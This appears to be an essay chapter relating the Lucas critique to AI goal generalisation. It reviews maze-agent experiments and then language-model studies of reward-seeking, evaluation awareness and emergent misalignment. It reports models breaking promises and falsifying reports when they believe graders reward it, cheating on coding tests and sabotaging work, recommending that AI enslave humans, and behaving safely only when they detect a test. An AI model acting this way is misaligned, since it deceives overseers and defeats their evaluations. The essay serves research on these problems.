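The theorem applies to people who know only the agent's behaviour. The developers of an AI system also know how they trained it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

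The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This supports treating the goal as stable in new situations.

They then built a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of values for its colour and its shape. Training raises both until the rewarded object's total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 5 and shape gets four fifths of any increase in this kind of network. After training on a red cross, crosses are worth 4 and red is worth 1. When the agent next trains on a red diamond, red already contributes 1, so the total has to rise by only 4, which leaves diamonds at 3.2 and red at 1.8. The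 agent will then choose a black cross over a black diamond more often than not, although its latest training rewarded only diamonds.

The real agents showed these patterns. They kept valuing features from the first stage, and when a feature appeared in both stages, they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. The model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

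In Lucas's terms, they were estimating θ(λ), where θ is the agent's goal and λ is its training. The goal stays roughly fixed when the maze changes, but it changes when the training changes. The parameters meant to stay fixed measure how readily a network learns each feature, and they may not carry over to other networks. In these mazes shape usually mattered more than colour, while Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the diagonal line. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests.

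### Inside a maze-solving network

Researchers can also look inside the agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the 25 squares at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose at some junction between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behaviour well.

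The choice depended partly on distance. Mini and colleagues could predict it in 82.4 per cent of mazes from three distance measures. A preference for nearby cheese would be compatible with a fixed goal, since a person may also walk to a nearby café and not to a distant one. But the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the walk, and a good planner would have no reason to consider distance measured through walls. The network seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close, so the situation affects what the agent pursues as well as how it gets there.

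About halfway through the network there are 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with the ones the network produced for another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the junction in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

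The edit seems to have changed something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to the agent's goal. It worked because the network still tended to go towards whatever the grids marked. The result supports the structural model in one way, since it shows that researchers can change one part of a trained network while the rest keeps working normally.

The separation was incomplete. Editing the grids could not send the agent to every part of the maze and had less effect than moving the real cheese, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal numbers. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar quantity for the corner attracted the agent when added but had no effect when subtracted. If the network stored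 the strength of each goal as a single number, adding and subtracting should both have worked.

### Objections to the distinction

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objects to the word "misgeneralization" in his essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He points out that evolution shaped primates to leave descendants, but the ones that became clever enough to invent condoms had never been pursuing reproductive fitness, so they weren't misapplying a concept of it. Similarly, an AI that makes people happy in training might have a flawed idea of happiness, or a mixture of other drives that happened to produce happy people under those conditions. Soares thinks these problems need different solutions.

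Some readers replied in the comments that "mis" refers to the programmer's intentions, as when someone says their software did the wrong thing. Another argued that the goal is only one that outsiders attribute to a system to predict its behaviour. One of the CoinRun researchers said that an AI with a flawed idea of happiness could still be earning full reward, so the fault would lie in the reward. The researcher also conceded that their definition had many flaws, partly because it is questionable to apply a reward function to situations outside training.

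The replies are a fair defence of the word, but the experiments give Soares's second possibility some support. The coin had no noticeable effect on the critic's estimates in CoinRun, and the maze network behaved as if several tendencies were competing. Predicting such an agent requires knowing how the balance between those tendencies shifts with the situation, which a single goal doesn't describe.

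It can also be hard to tell whether the goal or the capability has failed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid while avoiding lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This is a capability failure by the definitions above, because the agent wasn't competently pursuing anything else.

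Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining situations and then trying to reach them. Some of these situations are impossible. In one test game, the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster, and it can't drop either once it has them. An agent that already holds the sword may still plan to reach a situation in which it doesn't. It is still trying to defeat the monster but has misjudged what it can reach, though an observer might think it has a strange goal. The agents did significantly better when Zhao added a component that learned to reject unreachable targets.

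The distinction between goals and capabilities still holds in principle if "goal" means the agent's final aim and intermediate targets count as part of its planning. In practice, an observer would have to see the agent's plans, or test it in many situations, to know whether a target was final or intermediate.

### Training against the wrong goal

The CoinRun result with randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of levels suggests an easy remedy of including some *telling levels*, where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. In theory, one such level removes the ambiguity as Friedl and colleagues define it. But real training doesn't produce perfect agents, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed why a few may not be enough.

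Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that training stops once the agent's average is within 2 points of the best possible. If the wrong goal lowers the score in only 1 per cent of training levels, it lowers the average by at most 1 point, so training may stop while the agent still has that goal. If the wrong goal then lowers the score by more than 50 points in every level after training, the agent will lose more than 50 points on average.

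Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training for *minimax regret* instead. An agent's regret in a level is its shortfall from the best possible score, and the aim is to make its largest regret in any level as small as possible. A second program looks for levels where the regret is high and trains the agent on those. If the agent always runs to the corner, the program will keep finding levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The researchers proved that an agent within 2 points of the best possible by this standard will lose at most 2 points on average in any mixture of the levels available to the program.

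Researchers tested regret-based training in three maze games. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced the intended behaviour only when about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the intended goal from an unintended one. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the true best score for each, worked in every game even when only 1 training level in 100,000 made this distinction.

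Outside such experiments, nobody knows the best possible score, so the method has to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has achieved in a level. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate made the agent's regret look too small in levels with few chests, because the agent rarely did well there by luck. As a result, the method that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training. When the original mixture contained no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the method succeeded only if its edits could create some.

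Another approach is to let the agent keep learning after conditions change. A *CoinRun* agent that did this received no rewards in the new levels, but it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Minimax regret also requires designers to supply the right reward in every level the program might find. They can do this for a coin, but not for the choice between the yellow gem and the red line unless they have decided which one they want. For such cases, Shah and colleagues suggest training a system to keep track of all the goals that fit its training and to ask a person when they conflict. But a system that acts only when all those goals agree may be too cautious to be useful.

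## Language models: what stays fixed when training or testing conditions change

The CoinRun agent played only one game, so researchers could test it by moving the coin. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, answers questions, writes programs and operates other software, and its developers need to know how it will behave in situations they have never tried. They first train the network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Then they *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users. Finally they use reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* (usually a program or another model) scores the model's attempts at tasks.

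A forecaster would like to find a deep parameter in the finished model. One candidate is a goal, such as helping the user or getting a high score. Modern models can finish long tasks that nobody has scripted, which is easier to explain if they are aiming at something. Another candidate is a character, or *persona*. The first stage of training teaches the network to imitate many kinds of writer, and on this account the later stages mostly select one of them to play the assistant. An honest character would then be honest in new situations too. Or the model may have no deep parameter, only a very large number of habits, each tied to a particular kind of context. The taxi network performed well but could hardly recover from a wrong turn, which shows that good performance doesn't require anything more general.

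The three accounts predict different things.

| Change | Fixed goal of a high score | Fixed honest persona | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that graders now reward something else | Behaviour follows the grader | Little change | Little change |
| The developer fine-tunes it on one narrow kind of bad behaviour | Bad behaviour where the model expects it to score well | The persona itself may change, with effects everywhere | Change only in similar situations |
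| It meets an unfamiliar kind of task | Does what it expects to score well | Does what an honest assistant would do | Hard to predict |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Suppose a developer wants honest reports and the grader rewards them. A model with the developer's goal and a model with the goal of a high score will both report honestly. In CoinRun, researchers could make training favour the intended goal by moving the coin in a few levels. That doesn't work here, because the grader decides the score in every training episode. A model that always predicts the grader correctly never loses a point, so training doesn't select against it.

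*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals by changing the model's beliefs instead. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper studies four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training.

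The researchers made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers measured how much more often the model wrote code in a given style when the grader preferred it than when the other party did.

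Telling the model about the grader in its instructions would have been easier, but capable models tend to suspect that they are being tested. One model in such an experiment reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The experiment needs the two parties to want conflicting things. In early trials, the researchers taught models about one party at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. Documents saying that users want the opposite rule out this explanation.

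In Lucas's terms, the experiment changes the agent's beliefs about the policy while keeping its goals fixed. Economists can only wait for a change of regime or survey people about their expectations, as Klein wanted to do.

Most of the tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the shift towards the grader's preference was larger in late versions than in early ones. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, the leadership and European law, the shifts changed comparatively little. So later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's wishes.

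The researchers then repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
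| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early version, and 68 times as high for the late version. Someone who had seen the late version only under the second belief would have recorded fairly honest behaviour, but that behaviour depended on both the model's aim and its belief about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

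To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the copy meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 before that training, and 15 points in the other, up from 2.

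### How clean the intervention was

The experiment assumes that the documents change only one belief, but they may have other effects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's internal activity, which simple tools can detect. In the honesty test, the early version of o3 broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent to the model. Comparing the two copies removes any side effect they share, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either percentage.

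The evidence that reinforcement learning causes reward-seeking is more limited. It comes from one run of one family of models on short programming tasks, and the rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such effect when trying the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents need more work, since they had to revise their own many times. Olmo's training may also have been different. Either way, the evidence does not justify assuming that every model becomes a reward-seeker.

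A model might also side with the grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because it wants to avoid being changed by training so that it can pursue something else later. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. Models with these motivations might behave the same way in this experiment but differently once no grader has any power over them. The experiment separates what the grader wants from what the users want, but it doesn't identify the motive behind the model's behaviour, a question Armstrong and Mindermann also left open for agents in general.

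### Insecure code and a change of character

The best evidence for the persona account is a surprising result from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended that AI systems enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

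A language model trained to write unsafe code without disclosing it also made hostile remarks. The persona account explains this better than the alternatives, since the sort of character who would secretly hand over unsafe code might well say such things. If the model consisted of separate habits, it should have learned only to write bad code. A goal of scoring well wouldn't lead us to expect hostile remarks either.

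Two further experiments in the same paper support this reading. When the user in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, training on the same code no longer made the model hostile, so the effect depended on what the code implied about its author. Similarly, the 10-shekel day-care fine in Haifa may have changed what it meant to be late. But a model fine-tuned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request was hostile only when the phrase appeared. So the model's character, if that is the right word, can depend on the context.

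Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside fine-tuned models of this kind and found internal patterns that controlled the effect. The strongest was also active on text by morally dubious characters. Weakening this pattern made the answers less harmful, and further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. The narrow training seems to have mostly strengthened something the network had learned from its original training text.

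*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "environment-invariant motivations" to mean features that lie between what a language model reads and the words it picks, not feelings. If these features are invariant, they are the nearest thing the model has to deep parameters, because they would stay the same when the situation changed, but not when the training changed.

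Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including tests in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them with adversarial requests.

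Broad effects don't always follow, however. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises two attempts to produce them with reinforcement learning. In the first, Anthropic let a model learn to cheat in its real coding environments, and the model also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed prevented much of this, which fits the persona account, because cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character. In the second, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models, which reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became worse in other ways.

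To forecast with the persona account, a developer also needs to know which training examples shape the persona, and this is hard to tell from the examples themselves. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. The model had been fine-tuned on answers written by another model, the "teacher". The traits remained when certain small sets of questions were removed from the training data, but disappeared when those questions were kept and a different teacher answered them. Deleting every example that showed the bad behaviour could therefore still leave a model that behaved badly.

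### How much of the behaviour a goal explains

The goal account would be more useful if one could say how well it fits a given model. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024. It starts with an as-if description in which the agent pursues a certain goal with a certain degree of skill, and asks how much better this description predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does. For choices between equally many options each time,

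goal-directedness = average of log₂(probability the description gave to the actual choice) + log₂(number of options),

using whichever degree of skill fits best.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which has a coin behind it. If it always picks the coin, the result is 1 bit, the maximum. If it picks the coin 90 per cent of the time, the result is 0.53 bits, and if it picks the coin half the time, 0.

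Now suppose the coin is always behind the right-hand door. An agent that always goes right scores 1 bit for the goal "get the coin" and 1 bit for the goal "go right". If the coin is then placed behind either door at random, the agent scores 0 bits for "get the coin" and still scores 1 bit for "go right". So the measure distinguishes the two goals only in situations where they lead to different actions. The results also depend on which goals the researcher considers. If "always do what this agent does" counts as a goal, every predictable agent scores highly. MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure only in small simulated environments.

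In 2025 Everitt and another group of colleagues applied a related idea to language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model a goal and measured how fully it used its abilities to reach it. They tested those abilities separately on small sub-tasks, then calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully. For example, if a model would earn 20 points by choosing at random and 80 by using its abilities fully, a score of 60 is two thirds of the way from random choice to full use.

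Most of the models were not fully goal-directed by this standard. Each model's result was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder changed the result only moderately. A deep parameter should have this kind of consistency. But the result describes how hard a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, and doesn't measure goals it might have picked up in training. The models tested are also well behind today's.

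Assigned goals may not last either. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave models a goal and then exposed them to competing pressures over a long session. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text. This is the strongest evidence for the habit account, because a longer session gives the model more text to imitate while its assigned goal stays the same.

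None of the three accounts fully explains the results. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, which brings their account closer to the one based on habits. Habits are too narrow to explain the insecure-code experiments, but a persona that appears only with a certain phrase hardly stays fixed when conditions change.

### Which traits training favours

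If a model's traits depend on its training, a forecaster could still study the dependence itself, Lucas's θ(λ). Some researchers have borrowed a formula from evolutionary biology for this purpose, the *Price equation*. In a simple form it is

change in the average trait = covariance of growth and trait / average growth + change within each attempt.

Growth is the factor by which training multiplies the frequency of a given attempt. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and gets 50 right. It begins by restating the question in 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, or 40 per cent of attempts. Training then makes each right answer twice as common relative to each wrong one. The model now restates the question in (2 × 30 + 10) / (2 × 50 + 50), or 46.7 per cent of attempts. The first term gives exactly this 6.7-point rise, which would happen even if restating the question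 did nothing to help. The second term covers traits that change while the text stays the same, such as the internal activity that accompanies an answer.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model's internal features during reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The experiment held the features constant for any given text, so only the equation's first term remained. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and path of the change varied between features. The equation accounted for the changes accurately.

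Changes during training are easier to explain afterwards than to forecast, because the covariance shifts as the model learns and has to be measured again at each step. In this experiment, the features levelled off early while the share of correct answers kept rising. The Lucas critique describes the same difficulty, since a covariance measured at the start of training reflects conditions that the training itself will change.

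In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, which researchers had mostly argued about in words. It predicts, for example, that spreading the same amount of training over more varied tasks will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

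Training on more kinds of task can favour thinking about what the grader wants over habits that each work in only one kind. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts in training. In each kind of task, a habit that works only there leads to success in 10 per cent of attempts at the start, and thinking about what the grader wants leads to success in 0.1 per cent. With one kind of task, training reinforces the habit 10,000 times and thinking about the grader 100 times. With 200 kinds and 500 attempts at each, training reinforces each habit only 50 times, but still reinforces thinking about the grader 100 times. The counts are equal at 100 kinds of task.

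If thinking about the grader had been ten times rarer at the start, they would have been level at 1,000. *Physics of RL* works out a toy model of this kind in more detail and also finds that more variety can make up for a lower starting frequency. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The count assumes that thinking about the grader in one task strengthens it in all the others, and that habits don't carry over at all. Real models are probably somewhere in between. More importantly, doing what the user wants also works in every task if the graders are accurate. Varied training therefore favours both doing what the user wants and thinking about the grader over narrow habits, but it doesn't favour either one over the other. So although varied training helped Xu's networks and fixed the CoinRun agent, it might make a language model more predictable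 without giving it the intended goal. Which one the model ends up with depends on how often the graders are wrong and how common each strategy was beforehand.

### Test results as a regularity of the testing regime

Developers test models before release, partly to predict how they will behave afterwards. These predictions may fail if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

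Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it takes the situation for a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If q is the share of cases it takes for tests, then

rate of misbehaviour = 1 × q + 10 × (1 − q) per cent.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be tests and 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real use, and let q be the share of cases it takes to be tests. In the developer's tests q is 0.9, so the measured rate is 1.9 per cent. Among real users q is 0.2, and the rate is 8.2 per cent. If the developer then builds more realistic tests, so that q falls to 0.5, the measured rate rises to 5.5 per cent although the model has not changed. The 1.9 per cent figure is a reduced form that holds in one testing regime. The underlying rates of 1 and 10 per cent might survive a change of regime, but the developer can learn them only by finding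 out, case by case, whether the model took the situation to be a test.

There is a good deal of evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Højmark and colleagues picked out one example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the users' as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

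A model may also notice that it is being graded without writing anything about it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Awareness of being graded does not prove reward-seeking, but a model could hardly make its behaviour depend on a test it had no way of noticing.

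Training can make a model's behaviour depend on whether it appears to be under test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. Sometimes their ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut spread, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem.

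Training a model on the failures that tests uncover may not fix the problem. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the possibility that such training changes the model's beliefs about its graders but not its values. The model would then behave well in situations where it had learned to expect a check, but not necessarily elsewhere.

One response is to vary the model's belief about whether it is being tested, as the hospital could vary the share of patients on the second drug. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it acted as it would in real use even when the text showed signs of a test. This works if the alteration changes only that belief, which also had to be true of the invented documents.

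Lucas's households also look ahead, and some models now do something similar. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons, without prompting, that its present actions might influence later training and make similar actions more likely. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of. A model with other goals could reason in the same way, behaving well while it expected training to follow and stopping when it no longer did. If a developer then announced a change in which conversations it used for training, the model's behaviour might change in all of them.

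Predicting how the next model will behave is harder than predicting how one model will behave under different tests, because the next model's training will differ too. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research gives this as a reason for making evaluations secondary in its research. It writes that evaluations help to form hypotheses about the current training regime but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

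### Where the comparison with Lucas is weak

Firms in Lucas's examples change their decision rules when the tax credit changes. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same after release until the developer trains it again. While the weights are fixed, the model's decision rule is literally invariant, because a policy change doesn't alter the probability of any answer to a given input. Predictions of its behaviour can still fail when it receives inputs that nobody tested.

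This difference is smaller than it seems because a fixed network can contain a rule that depends on circumstances. Ana also followed a fixed routine, which was to look up the tax every morning. A model that reads about a new monitoring policy in its instructions and acts accordingly is like her. A model that keeps doing what its old graders rewarded is like Ben, who had forgotten where his 30 dollars came from. The late versions of o3 were like Ben in that experiment, and the researchers had to give them extra training before they learned what the grader rewarded.

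Because a model's weights are fixed, AI developers can copy it, put it in any situation they can construct, and run it thousands of times, which no central bank can do with an economy. They can therefore observe how the model behaves in those situations without a theory of its goals. This doesn't work for situations they can't construct convincingly, and there are more of those when the model recognises tests.

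The comparison with Lucas is also weak because he could calculate the new behaviour, which nobody can do for a language model. He assumed that firms maximise profit, so he could work out how strongly they would respond to an occasional tax credit. A perfect reward-seeker would have broken its promise every time under one belief and never under the other, but the late version of o3 broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time respectively, and no theory predicted either figure. The experiment shows the direction of the change, but its size has to be measured.

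Lucas also assumes that people hold correct beliefs about the new policy. Højmark and colleagues note that current language models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. A regulator who required random checks on models in use could not assume that the models would know about them. Any change in the models' behaviour would depend on whether their training data or instructions mentioned the checks, and on whether the models believed it.
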